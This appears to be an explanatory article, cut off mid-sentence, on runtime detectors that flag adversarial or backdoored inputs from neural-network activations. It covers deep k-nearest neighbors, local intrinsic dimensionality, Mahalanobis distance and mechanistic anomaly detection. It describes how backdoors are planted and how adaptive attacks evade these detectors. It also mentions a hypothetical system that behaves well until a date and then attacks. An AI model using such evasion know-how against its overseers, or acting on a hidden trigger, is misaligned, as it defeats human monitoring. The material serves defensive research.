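# Detecting anomalous or backdoored inputs at runtime from neighborhood structure in hidden layers

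## Reading hidden layers to judge an input

Runtime anomaly detection checks each input to a trained neural network and raises an alarm when the input, or the network's handling of it, departs from the normal pattern. One family of methods compares the numbers computed in the network's hidden layers, between input and output, with those computed for trusted inputs. Security researchers developed many of these methods to protect image classifiers from attack. Some AI safety researchers have since become interested in using them to detect when a deployed model reaches its output by an unusual internal process, even if the output looks fine.

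### Layers, activations and distance

A neural network works in stages, or layers. Take a small network that reads handwritten digits. Its input is a grey image of 28 by 28 pixels, which makes 784 numbers. The first layer forms, say, 128 weighted sums of those numbers, replaces any negative sum with zero, and passes the 128 results on. The second layer does the same to what it receives, with weights of its own, and so on until the last layer gives ten scores, one per digit. The highest score is the prediction. In symbols, each layer before the last computes

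$h_\ell = \sigma(W_\ell h_{\ell-1} + b_\ell)$

where $h_0$ is the input, $W_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ are numbers fixed during training, and $\sigma$ is the step that removes negatives. The vector $h_\ell$ is the layer's *activation* for that input. The layers between input and output are the hidden layers. A language model has the same general plan, but it produces one vector per layer for every token (a word or piece of a word), so anyone building a detector must also choose which tokens to look at.

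An activation is a list of numbers, so it marks a point in space, and two inputs can be close together or far apart at a given layer. The most familiar measure is Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between two vectors' coordinates. The vectors (2, 0, 1) and (1, 2, 3) differ by 1, −2 and −2, so their distance is √9, or 3. The vector (2, 1, 1) is closer to (2, 0, 1), at a distance of 1.

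Distance between raw pixels is a poor measure of how similar two images are, since moving a dog a few centimeters to the left can change many of the pixels. Training tends to bring images of the same class together in the later layers, even when their pixels differ. A well-known figure in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, which introduced the image classifier AlexNet, shows five test photographs beside the training photographs whose activations in the last hidden layer were closest to theirs.

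### Adversarial, backdoored and unfamiliar inputs

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly at test time so that an ordinary network gets it wrong. The US standards agency NIST (2025) says in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that a person typically still sees the original class, while the network outputs a class the attacker chose. In the laboratory, attackers usually find the alteration by optimization, changing the pixels in whatever direction most raises the wrong class's score. Real attackers often use cruder methods. NIST describes a study of a commercial phishing-page detector in which researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 inputs that the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had made them by cropping, masking or blurring images, without optimization.

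A backdoor is behavior that someone plants in a model and that appears only when the input carries a trigger. *Backdoor Learning* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the classic method with a black square as the trigger. The attacker stamps the square on the bottom right corner of some training images and relabels them all as "0". The trained network classifies clean digits correctly but classifies any digit with the square as a zero. The altered training images are poisoned data, and a test image with the square is a backdoored input. The paper also describes an attack on an image classifier that needed no training data, because the attackers flipped 84 bits out of the 88 million that stored the network's weights.

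Adversarial and backdoor attacks both end with a modified input and a wrong answer, but they differ in ways that matter for detection. According to Li and colleagues, an attacker making an adversarial example must query a finished model many times to work out the alteration, whereas an attacker who planted a backdoor already knows the trigger and only has to present it. Adversarial examples exploit places where a network's responses diverge from a person's, while a backdoored network has used spare capacity to learn an extra link between the trigger and the target label. It seems reasonable to hope that this link leaves a mark in the activations.

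Inputs can also be anomalous without an attacker, because they differ from the training data. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) distinguishes two such cases. In a semantic shift, the input belongs to a category the network never learned, such as a bicycle. In a covariate shift, the category is familiar but the conditions are new, as when a system trained in daylight runs at night. Researchers disagree about which of these should raise an alarm. *COOkeD* (2025) counts night-time images of known categories as normal because a classifier ought to handle them, while the 2024 paper argues for a separate detector because the system's accuracy may drop on them. What counts as anomalous therefore depends on what the defender wants to catch.

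### The task at runtime

The defender has the trained model and a *reference set*, a collection of inputs believed to be normal (also called the trusted, clean or validation set). Before deployment, the defender runs the reference set through the model and stores the activations, or some summary of them. When the model processes a new input, the detector computes a single number, the anomaly score, from the resulting activations. If the score exceeds a threshold, the detector flags the input. *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) uses this setup and lets the user adjust the threshold according to how many misses and false alarms are tolerable.

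The defender has no labeled examples of bad inputs to train an ordinary classifier, so detection depends on the reference set. If that set contains backdoored inputs, the detector will treat them as normal. If it leaves out a legitimate use of the model, the detector may flag that use whenever it occurs.

Judging an input at runtime resembles two other tasks. One is cleaning a training set, where the defender has all the data at once and tries to remove the poisoned part before anyone deploys the model. The other is deciding whether a finished network contains a backdoor without seeing the trigger, which can be very hard. Li and colleagues report that Guo and colleagues designed a backdoor that a secret rearrangement of the network's weights switches on, and proved that deciding whether a given network hides such a rearrangement is NP-complete. This means that no efficient general method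 exists unless P = NP.

The defender has an advantage at runtime because the attacker must reveal the trigger to use it. Erik Jenner, in *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection*, argues that recognizing a triggered input looks more tractable than extracting the trigger from the model, and is arguably enough. Runtime detection also suits people who download a model someone else trained, since they have no training data to clean but do control how inputs are handled. However, the detector must judge a single input quickly, without seeing the group it belongs to.

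### Scoring a detector

Suppose a tester runs a detector on ten normal inputs and four backdoored ones, and it gives these anomaly scores:

- normal: 0.5, 0.8, 1.0, 1.1, 1.3, 1.6, 1.9, 2.2, 2.7, 3.4
- backdoored: 1.8, 2.9, 3.8, 4.5

With the threshold at 2.5, the detector flags three of the four backdoored inputs, a *true-positive rate* of 75%. It also flags two of the ten normal inputs, a *false-positive rate* of 20%. *Precision* is the share of alarms that are correct, here three out of five. Moving the threshold trades one kind of error for the other:

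| Threshold | Backdoored inputs flagged | Normal inputs flagged | True-positive rate | False-positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 10 | 100% | 40% | 50% |
| 2.5 | 3 of 4 | 2 of 10 | 75% | 20% | 60% |
| 3.5 | 2 of 4 | 0 of 10 | 50% | 0% | 100% |

*AUROC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well the scores separate bad inputs from normal ones without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that a random bad input scores higher than a random normal one. Four bad and ten normal inputs make 40 pairs. The backdoored input at 1.8 scores higher than six normal ones, the one at 2.9 scores higher than nine, and the other two score higher than all ten. The bad input therefore scores higher in 35 of the 40 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.875. Chance would give 0.5, and perfect separation would give 1.

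A detector with a high AUROC can still have low precision, because precision depends on how common bad inputs are. With 1,000 normal inputs instead of ten, the middle row of the table would give about 203 alarms, of which three would be correct. A defender can estimate the false-positive rate by scoring held-out reference inputs, but cannot estimate the true-positive rate without examples of the attack.

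All these figures cover only the attacks that the tester tried. An *adaptive attack*, one designed with knowledge of the defense, can do far better. NIST notes that Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial examples, and that Tramèr and colleagues later circumvented 13 defenses.

### Mechanistic anomaly detection

AI safety researchers' interest in this problem began with *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), which imagines a model that predicts what cameras will show, and planning software that searches for actions whose predicted footage looks good. Some of those actions might look good only because they tamper with the cameras. In the standard example, the model predicts that a diamond in a vault will still be on camera in an hour, and the diamond's owner wants to know whether that is because the diamond will still be there.

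In the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (November 2022), Paul Christiano describes an approach from joint work with Mark Xu. It starts with a set of situations in which a diamond appears on camera and really is in a vault. In the model's predictions for these situations, millions of pixels, seen from several angles, agree on one stable object. The next step is to find an explanation of how the model's weights produce that regularity, called the "normal reason". For instance, the explanation might be that cameras pick up light from an arrangement of atoms that stays put. The method then tests whether the same explanation holds for each new input on which the diamond appears safe. If a robber swaps the diamond for a perfect fake between two frames, the picture does not change, but the explanation fails because the atoms did not stay put.

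Let $f(x)$ be some property of the model's output on input $x$, $D$ the reference set, and $x^*$ a new input. *Mechanistic anomaly detection* is the problem of determining how much of the deviation $f(x^*) - \mathbb{E}[f]$ comes from the reasons that explain the variation of $f$ on $D$, and how much comes from new ones.

Christiano also sketched a rule for deciding which inputs to flag. Suppose the model's prediction that the diamond looks safe has three possible sources on the reference distribution: nobody tries to steal it (95%), a defense stops a thief (4.5%), or someone tampers with the cameras (0.5%). The defender knows that bad sources account for less than 1% of cases, but not which sources are bad. The defender therefore considers every set of sources that covers at least 99% of cases, and flags a new input if any such set fails to explain it. "No theft" and "thief stopped" together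 cover 99.5% and leave out tampering, so the rule flags tampering. Every qualifying set includes "thief stopped", so a successful defense passes. But if thieves almost never came, with "no theft" at 99.2% and "thief stopped" at 0.5%, "no theft" would qualify alone, and the rule would flag a clever, legitimate defense as well as tampering. Christiano considered such false alarms on novel good behavior a severe problem and offered only a tentative repair, which relies on several independent sensors.

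The larger gap is that there is no agreed definition of a "reason". Christiano said so at the time, and Jenner calls finding a definition arguably the biggest part of the problem.

The motivation extends beyond cameras. In an interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan (2023), Xu discussed a system that checks the date each day, behaves well before day 50 and attacks people afterwards. If training stops at day 40, no test of its behavior will reveal the problem. But an accurate explanation of its good behavior has to include that the date check always gave the same result. On day 50 the result changes, and a detector could flag the change without knowing what the system will do next. Xu argued that with a million clean examples, a detector could flag everything not seen before and the expected false-positive rate would still be around one in a million. This holds only while new inputs come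 from the same distribution as the clean ones.

### Distance is not mechanism

Christiano distinguishes outlying inputs from abnormal processes, since a model can behave anomalously on an ordinary input and normally on a strange one. Xu's example of the second case is a network that has learned to add and may use the same method on larger numbers than it has ever seen. Its activations could still lie far from every reference activation, and a distance-based detector would then flag a normal computation.

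It is easy to construct the opposite error, in which an input triggers a different mechanism but is almost no farther from normal inputs than they are from one another. Suppose a layer has 1,001 numbers. On normal inputs, 1,000 of them vary independently, each with variance 1, and the last stays at zero. Two normal inputs then typically lie about √2000, or 44.72, apart. Now suppose an otherwise ordinary input switches the last number to 1, which redirects the output. This input's typical distance from a reference input is √2001, or 44.73.

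A distance measure that compares each number's movement with its usual spread would pick out the switch in this case. But it would react just as strongly to a number that tracks the calendar year. Xu raised this problem himself, noting that a model trained before 2024 will meet the date 2024 for the first time, which doesn't necessarily mean anything is wrong. Distance in activation space is therefore indirect evidence about mechanism, and it takes experiments to find out how good that evidence is. Much practical work uses distance as a stand-in for mechanism anyway. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for “Quirky” Language Models*, for example, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) train detectors on internal features to flag test inputs that differ substantially from those in the training environment.

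Researchers usually test these detectors on backdoors, because they know which inputs trigger the planted behavior. The Alignment Research Center post recommends backdoors for that reason, and suggests a harder version of the test in which the defender must choose a detection method before the attacker decides how to insert the backdoor. Jenner cautions against reading too much into success on such tests, because a model backdoored through poisoning has already produced its bad behavior in training, whereas the model that safety researchers worry about most would be misbehaving for the first time.

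## Deep k-nearest neighbors and local intrinsic dimensionality

Suppose an attacker alters a photograph of a panda so that a network labels it a school bus. The pixels still resemble those of other panda photographs, but the output matches that of buses, so the image's representation must move from one group to the other somewhere in the layers between. *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2018) describes a detector based on this observation. At every layer, the detector checks whether the training examples nearest to the input belong to the class the network finally predicts.

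### Counting neighbors that disagree

The method works with an ordinary trained network and its labeled training set. For a new input, the detector finds the $k$ training examples with the closest activations at each layer and retrieves their labels. Papernot and McDaniel measured closeness by the angle between activation vectors (cosine similarity). They used hashing to find approximate nearest neighbors faster, because the early layers of their networks produced tens of thousands of activations per image.

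The detector then gives each candidate class $j$ a *nonconformity* score, which is the number of neighbors, over all layers, whose label is not $j$:

$\alpha(x, j) = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \left|\{ i \in N_\ell(x) : y_i \neq j \}\right|$

Here $N_\ell(x)$ is the set of $k$ nearest neighbors at layer $\ell$, and $y_i$ is the label of neighbor $i$. Take a digit classifier with three layers and $k = 5$:

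| Layer | Labels of the five nearest neighbors | Disagree with "7" | Disagree with "1" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7, 7, 1, 1, 9 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 7, 7, 7, 7, 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | 7, 7, 7, 7, 7 | 0 | 5 |
| Total | | 4 | 12 |

Whether 4 is a high score depends on how often the neighbors of normal inputs have a different label from the input itself. The defender therefore holds out a *calibration set* of labeled normal inputs from training and computes each one's nonconformity for its true label. The *p-value* of a candidate class is the share of calibration scores at least as high as the new input's score for that class. If 6 of 100 calibration scores are 4 or higher, the class "7" has a p-value of 0.06, and if none is 12 or higher, the class "1" has a p-value of 0.

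The method predicts the class with the highest p-value, and that p-value is the prediction's *credibility*. The prediction's *confidence* is one minus the second-highest p-value. Here the method predicts "7" with credibility 0.06 and confidence 1. No other digit is a plausible answer, but only 6% of normal images have such weak support for their own label, so an anomaly detector should use credibility.

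Summing disagreements across layers loses their order. Three disagreements at the first layer and none at the last give the same total as none at the first and three at the last, although the second pattern would be much odder in a working classifier. Topological Evolution Dynamics, a later method, keeps the layers separate by using rank trajectories.

### What the calibration guarantees

Comparing a new score with calibration scores is a form of *conformal prediction*, a statistical technique with a guarantee. As Feng, Reich and colleagues explain in *DANCE* (2026), the guarantee requires exchangeability, meaning that shuffling the new input and the calibration inputs would not change their joint distribution.

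If a new input is exchangeable with 100 calibration inputs, its score for its true label is equally likely to hold any of the 101 places in the ranking. The chance that six or fewer calibration scores match or exceed it is therefore at most 7 in 101, or 6.9%. Credibility is the highest p-value of any class, so it is at least as high as the true class's p-value. A defender who rejects inputs with credibility of 0.06 or less will therefore reject at most about 7% of normal inputs, for any network and any kind of data.

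The guarantee limits false alarms but not missed attacks, because attackers choose their inputs, so those inputs are not exchangeable with the calibration set. The limit on false alarms also no longer holds when normal use changes. A defender who raises the threshold to catch more attacks will also reject a share of normal inputs roughly equal to the new threshold, or a smaller share if scores are tied.

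### Unfamiliar images and standard attacks

Papernot and McDaniel tested the method on MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (photographed house numbers) and GTSRB (traffic signs), with $k = 75$ and calibration sets of 750 to 850 images. Accuracy on normal images hardly changed when the neighbor vote replaced the network's own answer. It went from 99.2% to 99.1% on MNIST and from 90.6% to 90.9% on SVHN.

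They then tested the networks on images from outside the training distribution. When the MNIST network received letters from computer fonts, the mean credibility was 6%, while the network's output probability for its chosen digit averaged 33%. For digits rotated by 45 degrees, the figures were 9% and 31%. For the SVHN network, given photographs of animals and objects, they were 15% and 52%. This comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of credibility, because the two numbers are on different scales and normal inputs also get lower credibilities than output probabilities. The averages also don't show how much the scores for normal and unfamiliar images overlap.

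The neighbors can also help a person judge an alarm by suggesting what the network was responding to, which a low credibility score alone does not show. An image classifier labeled a photograph of Barack Obama throwing an American football as "basketball". Papernot and McDaniel retrieved the closest training images at the last hidden layer and found basketball players, with a ball of similar color in the air. After they cropped out the football, the prediction changed to "racket", and the neighbors were tennis players, mostly dressed in white and on green backgrounds.

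The adversarial examples came from three standard attacks that were not designed to evade the detector. One was the Carlini-Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest change that produces a wrong answer. It cut the plain MNIST network's accuracy to 0.7%, but the neighbor vote still gave the right digit 94.4% of the time. The basic iterative method takes many small steps toward a wrong answer and continues after the network gives one. Against that attack, the neighbor vote was right only 16.8% of the time. On traffic signs, most adversarial images had a credibility below 0.5.

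In the early layers, adversarial traffic signs had neighbors from more classes than normal signs did. The wrong class became dominant among the neighbors only in later layers. The early neighbors often still belonged to the original class, so the vote across layers could recover the right answer.

### Why a vote without a gradient gave little protection

An attacker who knows about the detector must also change the input's neighbors. To test such an attack, Papernot and McDaniel picked an image from another class with a similar first-layer activation, then altered the input to bring its first-layer activation as close as possible to that image's. With pixel values from 0 to 1, the attack succeeded on 19.6% of MNIST images with changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, and on 70.0% of SVHN images with changes of up to 0.1. They argued that the successful images had become ambiguous or had turned into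 the wrong digit to a human, and that the method was therefore robust in the sense that mattered.

But this attack was harder than it needed to be, because the input only needs enough neighbors of the wrong class, not a match to any particular image. Attacking the neighbor vote directly is difficult because standard optimization follows a gradient, the rate at which the result changes with each pixel. A training image is either among the $k$ nearest or it isn't, so a tiny change to the input usually leaves the vote unchanged and the gradient is zero.

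*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) showed that such obstacles offer little protection. It examined nine published defenses, found that seven depended on hiding or corrupting the gradient, and broke six of those completely and one partially. Deep k-nearest neighbors was not among the nine, but the paper's general method of attack applies to it. The attacker replaces the step that has no gradient with a smooth approximation, whose gradient only has to point in roughly the right direction, then uses that gradient to decide how to change the input and tests the result against the real defense.

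A neighbor vote is easy to imitate with a smooth function, because activations and the distances between them change smoothly with the pixels. Suppose the $k$-th nearest neighbor is at distance 10, and a training image of the wrong class is at 10.1. That image's real vote is 0, and it stays 0 if the attacker moves the input slightly closer, to 10.05. The attacker can replace the real vote with $1/(1 + e^{4(d - 10)})$, where $d$ is the distance. This smooth vote rises from 0.40 to 0.45, so the attacker can tell that the move helped. A few more steps bring the distance below 10, and the real vote changes to 1.

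Sitawarin and Wagner (2019), in *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors*, built their attack in this way. They chose the 75 training images of a wrong class whose first-layer activations were closest to the input's, and then searched for the change $\delta$ that minimizes

$\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \sum_{i=1}^{75} s\!\left( \lVert h_\ell(x_i) - h_\ell(x + \delta) \rVert - \eta_\ell \right)$

where $s(u) = 1/(1 + e^{-4u})$ is the smooth step and $\eta_\ell$ is the typical distance from a training image to its 75th neighbor at layer $\ell$. The attacker needs the network's weights and the training set. On 9,250 MNIST test images the results were as follows, with the size of the change measured as Euclidean distance between images and with credibility averaged over successful attacks:

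| Attack | Accuracy left | Mean size of change | Mean credibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.83% | – | 0.66 |
| Papernot and McDaniel's, up to 0.2 per pixel | 88.91% | 2.66 | 0.08 |
| Smoothed vote, up to 0.2 per pixel | 17.44% | 3.48 | 0.10 |
| Smoothed vote, small Euclidean change | 0% | 2.16 | 0.05 |
| Smoothed vote, larger Euclidean change | 0.59% | 3.38 | 0.38 |

At the same per-pixel limit, the method looked robust against the original attack, but an attack using the smoothed vote broke it on most images. In the example that Sitawarin and Wagner illustrate, the first-layer neighbors generally still came from the correct class, while almost all the last-layer neighbors came from the wrong one. An attacker could therefore leave the early layers' neighbors mostly correct and still give the wrong class the most votes across all layers.

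### What credibility could still catch

Papernot and McDaniel claimed only that wrong answers would have low credibility, not that the vote would always be right. The table partly supports their claim about credibility. Most of the attacks limited to 0.2 per pixel had a credibility below 0.1. But if the defender rejected everything below 0.1, 28% of them would still pass, and so would 43% of the attacks at 0.3 per pixel. Accuracy on clean digits would drop from 98.83% to 91.15%. This drop comes from the threshold rather than the dataset, since a threshold of 0.1 allows for rejecting up to about a tenth of normal inputs. Sitawarin and Wagner also pointed out that their attack was not designed to raise credibility.

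Li, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *AdvKnn*, made a more effective attack by training a small network to imitate the proportions of the neighbor vote and following that network's gradient instead. The attack cut the method's accuracy on MNIST to about 6%. At a mean change of 3.0, smaller than in Sitawarin and Wagner's per-pixel attack, the adversarial images had a mean credibility of 0.46. In one of their tests, a threshold of 0.5 caught 71% of the attacks but also rejected 48% of clean images. Keeping the network secret would help somewhat, since the neighbor vote was still right on 70% to 76% of the images when they were used against a different network.

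In a follow-up, *Minimum-Norm Adversarial Examples on KNN and KNN-Based Models*, Sitawarin and Wagner (2020) used an attack that updates the set of target neighbors during the search and starts the search from several points. It succeeded on all 100 test images. Fooling the neighbor vote took a mean change of 1.75, compared with 1.40 for the undefended network. *Adversarial training*, which includes adversarial examples in the network's training data, raised the mean to 2.83, and none of the neighbor-based defenses they tested did better.

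Sitawarin and Wagner also found some evidence in favor of credibility. Making every neighbor at every layer come from the wrong class, which gives a credibility of 1, took a mean change of 4.03. When about 98% of neighbors came from the wrong class, credibility was at least 0.275 and the mean change was 3.39. Changes of this size were clearly visible and introduced features of the wrong digit. On MNIST, an attacker who wants the input to have high credibility must therefore alter the image more than twice as much as one who only wants to fool the undefended network. They warned that a better attack might reduce the change needed, and the result is for small grey images, where changes are hard to hide.

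### Local intrinsic dimensionality

Neighbor votes depend on labels, whereas *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2018) uses only the way distances to the neighbors grow.

Imagine normal activations spread evenly over a flat sheet inside a space with hundreds of dimensions. If an observer at a point on the sheet doubles the radius within which they count neighbors, the count goes up fourfold, as it would in any two-dimensional region. If the activations filled a three-dimensional region, the count would go up eightfold. The growth rate thus gives the number of dimensions in which the data spread out around that point. Let $F(r)$ be the probability that a random normal input lies within distance $r$ of the point $x$. The *local intrinsic dimensionality* (LID) of $x$ is

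$\mathrm{LID}(x) = \lim_{r \to 0} \dfrac{r\,F'(r)}{F(r)}$

On the sheet, $F(r) = cr^2$ for some constant $c$, and the formula gives $r \cdot 2cr / cr^2 = 2$. In practice nobody knows $F$, so Ma and colleagues estimated LID from the distances $r_1, \dots, r_k$ to the $k$ nearest neighbors:

$\widehat{\mathrm{LID}}(x) = -\left( \dfrac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \ln \dfrac{r_i}{r_k} \right)^{-1}$

For neighbor distances of 1, 2 and 4, the logarithms are ln(1/4) = −1.386, ln(2/4) = −0.693 and ln(4/4) = 0. Their mean is −0.693, so the LID estimate is 1/0.693, or about 1.44. Distances of 3, 3.5 and 4 give a higher estimate, about 7.1, because the neighbors are concentrated near the edge of the neighborhood, as they are in a space of many dimensions. Distances of 10, 20 and 40 give 1.44 again. The estimate depends on the ratios between the distances, not their size, so an input can be far from all its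 neighbors and still have a low LID.

Ma and colleagues expected adversarial examples to have a high LID. Normal images of a class vary in relatively few ways, so they occupy something like a thin sheet in the space of all possible images. An attacker can change every pixel independently and will almost certainly push the image off the sheet. Its neighbors will then come from several sheets and together span more dimensions than any single sheet.

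The local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) detector is a logistic regression trained on batches of 100 normal images, plus an adversarial copy and a randomly noisy copy of each. Its inputs are an image's LID estimates at every layer, computed from the 20 or 30 nearest normal images in the batch. It learns to separate the adversarial copies from the normal and noisy images, so unlike deep k-nearest neighbors, it needs examples of an attack in advance.

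On CIFAR-10, the local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) detector reached an AUROC of 0.989 against the Carlini-Wagner attack, compared with 0.938 for a combination of two earlier detectors. Against the simplest attack, a single step along the gradient, it reached 0.824. A detector trained only on that attack still scored between 0.82 and 0.93 on four others, which suggested that different attacks affect LID in similar ways. The signal came mostly from the last few layers.

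Ma and colleagues tried an adaptive attack that added the LID estimate to the quantity the attacker minimizes. The detector that used all layers caught every attempt. Against a detector that used only one layer, the attack still failed on at least 95.7% of images.

### Attacks that went deeper

Athalye and colleagues thought that this failure was due more to the attack than to the detector. The attack had no limit on how much it could change the image, so in principle it should always have succeeded, if necessary by turning the image into something else entirely. Its failure meant that the search had got stuck, again because of the neighbors. The gradient shows how to adjust the distances to the current nearest neighbors, but an attacker may need to reach a place with different neighbors, and the gradient doesn't show where that is.

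Athalye and colleagues evaded the LID detector with *high-confidence* adversarial examples, which they made without using the detector. Most attacks stop as soon as the wrong class has the highest score, which leaves the image just past the boundary between two classes. This attack continued until the wrong class was well ahead. With changes of at most 0.015 per pixel, it reduced the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 2%. The detector flagged 3% of these images (its true-positive rate) and 2% of unmodified ones (its false-positive rate), which is little better than flagging images at random.

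A likely explanation is that an image just past the boundary has neighbors from both sides, while one deep inside the wrong class's region has neighbors only from that class. If so, the high LID was a feature of the boundary, not of adversarial examples in general. Athalye and colleagues similarly asked whether a large LID was a by-product of certain attacks. Ma and colleagues had presented LID as a way to study adversarial examples, not as a finished defense.

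In *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, Lu, Chen and Yu (2018) tested whether a detector could learn to recognize high-confidence attacks from examples. They trained each detector on exactly the attack and confidence level it would face. On CIFAR-10, detection of the Carlini-Wagner attack still fell from 89% at the lowest confidence level to 40% at the highest. Training on a mixture of confidence levels was worse, with detection below 45% at every level. Attacks made on a different network and then transferred were also hard to detect. On MNIST, the detector flagged about 31% of the strongest transferred attacks, and the network misclassified nearly all the rest.

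Deep k-nearest neighbors had shown a similar weakness before anyone targeted it. It did far better against the attack that stopped at the boundary than against the one that continued past it. This matters for detecting abnormal processes more generally. An image deep inside the wrong class's region got its label through an abnormal process, because a change invisible to a person produced it, but by the last layers its activation may look like that of an ordinary member of the class.

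### Later uses

Researchers have since applied both ideas to other tasks. Feng and colleagues classify deep k-nearest neighbors as a conformal prediction method that uses an input's neighborhood, and propose a successor for models that embed images and text in one space. One of their scores for a label is the position of the first neighbor that has it. If the neighbors, from nearest to farthest, are labeled cat, cat, fox and dog, then "cat" scores 1, "fox" scores 3 and "dog" scores 4. Calibration sets a cutoff, and the method returns every label whose score is within it. The method is meant to express uncertainty about ordinary inputs, for which exchangeability is a reasonable assumption, not to detect attacks.

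Backdoors make it risky to use the training set as the reference set. If the training set includes enough poisoned images, a triggered input's nearest neighbors may all be poisoned, and the input would then have high credibility.

When very few images are poisoned, however, their isolation can reveal them. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (Huang, Erfani and colleagues, 2025) examines CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions. An attacker can backdoor CLIP by poisoning only 0.01% of its training data, or 100 images in a million. The paper reports that poisoned images had much sparser neighborhoods than clean ones, and that general-purpose outlier detectors could find them where several methods designed for backdoors failed.

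One of these detectors is a simplified version of the local outlier factor, a measure that reappears in tests on language models. The detector divides the distance from a point to its $k$-th neighbor by each neighbor's distance to its own $k$-th neighbor, then averages the ratios. If the point's distance is 6 and its two neighbors' distances are 2 and 3, the ratios are 3 and 2, and the score is 2.5. A refinement raises each ratio to the power of the neighbor's LID, to account for how volume grows with radius. In two dimensions, for example, tripling the radius multiplies the area by nine. If both neighbors have an LID of 2, the score becomes (9 + 4)/2, or 6.5. Here LID only corrects a measure of density for the shape of the data, and doesn't have to separate good inputs from bad ones itself. Huang and colleagues used these scores to clean a training set, not to judge inputs at runtime.

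*The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models* (Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues, 2025) measures the dimension of the cloud of points formed by a single prompt's tokens at each layer of a language model. It trains a linear classifier on the resulting profile to separate malicious prompts from benign ones before the model generates any text. The paper also finds that the dimension rises when the tokens are shuffled and correlates strongly with how poorly the model predicts the text. A detector built on this dimension could therefore flag garbled or unusual text as well as malicious text, and it might miss a malicious request written in fluent, predictable prose. *Geometry-Guided Adversarial Prompt Detection via Curvature and Local Intrinsic Dimension* (2025) also applies LID to prompts.

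## Mahalanobis distance from normal activations

Neighbor-based detectors compare each new input with individual training examples. A detector needs less computation if it summarizes the reference activations by their mean and spread, then measures how far a new activation is from the mean relative to the spread. Most detectors of this kind use the Mahalanobis distance, which P. C. Mahalanobis introduced in 1936.

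### Distance in units of normal spread

Let $\mu$ be the mean of the reference activations at some layer. Let $\Sigma$ be their covariance matrix, which has the variance of each number on its diagonal and the covariance of each pair of numbers elsewhere. The Mahalanobis distance of an activation $h$ is

$d(h) = \sqrt{(h - \mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h - \mu)}$

Suppose a layer has only two activations, which are uncorrelated and have means of 0 and variances of 4 and 0.25. The points (2, 0) and (0, 2) are both at a Euclidean distance of 2 from the mean. But the standard deviations are 2 and 0.5, so the first point is one standard deviation away and the second is four. Their Mahalanobis distances are √(4/4) = 1 and √(4/0.25) = 4.

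The distance also accounts for correlations. Suppose both variances are 1 and the correlation is 0.9, so the two numbers normally rise and fall together. The point (1, 1) scores 1.03, while (1, −1) scores 4.47. A detector can therefore flag an unusual combination of activations even when each one is within its normal range.

Many papers leave out the square root, which doesn't change the ranking of inputs. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2021) explain in *How is BERT surprised?* that if the activations follow a multivariate Gaussian, the squared distance is twice the negative log-likelihood plus a constant, so the farthest activations are also the least probable.

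### One Gaussian per class

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, turned this distance into a widely used detector for image classifiers. They gave each class $c$ its own mean $\mu_c$ but estimated a single covariance matrix for all classes, from the deviations of the $N$ training activations from their class means:

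$\Sigma = \dfrac{1}{N} \sum_c \sum_{i:\, y_i = c} (h_i - \mu_c)(h_i - \mu_c)^\top$

Geometrically, each class is an elliptical cloud of activations, and all the clouds have the same shape and orientation. An input's score at a layer is its squared Mahalanobis distance from the nearest class mean.

Lee and colleagues justified the Gaussian assumption by the form of the classifier. If every class were Gaussian with the same covariance, the probability of each class given the activation would have exactly the form that a network's last layer computes. They also found that assigning each image to the class with the nearest mean was about as accurate as the network's own predictions (94.1% against 93.6% for a ResNet on CIFAR-10). This is good evidence that the classes form separate groups. But many other distributions would give the same class probabilities, so it is weaker evidence about the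 shape of the groups far from their centers, which matters more for anomaly detection.

The full detector works as follows:

1. At each layer, average every channel of the image's activation over all positions, which leaves one number per channel.
2. Find the nearest class mean by Mahalanobis distance.
3. Change each pixel slightly in the direction that reduces this distance, run the altered image through the network, and compute its distance from the nearest mean.
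4. Add up the distances from all layers, each multiplied by a weight for that layer.

One test used a network trained to classify the ten kinds of object in CIFAR-10, with photographs of house numbers as the anomalies. At a false-positive rate of 5%, the method caught 54.5% of the anomalies using only the last layer, 92.3% when the pixel change was added, and 91.5% using all layers without the pixel change. The full method, with both, caught 96.4%. A detector that flagged inputs with low output probabilities caught 32.5%. The method also did better than local intrinsic dimensionality against most standard attacks. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet, its AUROC against the Carlini-Wagner attack was 0.958, compared with 0.822 for local intrinsic dimensionality.

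These were the best published results in 2018, but they depended on having examples of the anomaly in advance, which a defender often doesn't have. Lee and colleagues set the layer weights with a logistic regression trained on both normal images and these examples. For the house-number test, the tuning set contained 1,000 house-number images.

### Weights learned from the wrong anomaly

A logistic regression gives high weights to the layers that separate its training examples. If those examples look abnormal only in the last few layers, the early layers get weights near zero, and the detector misses new anomalies that appear only in the early layers. It has learned where one particular anomaly appears, which is narrower than recognizing departures from normal.

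Lee and colleagues measured the effect by tuning the detector on adversarial images from the single-step gradient attack and then testing it on unfamiliar images. For a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, it caught the following shares at a 5% false-positive rate:

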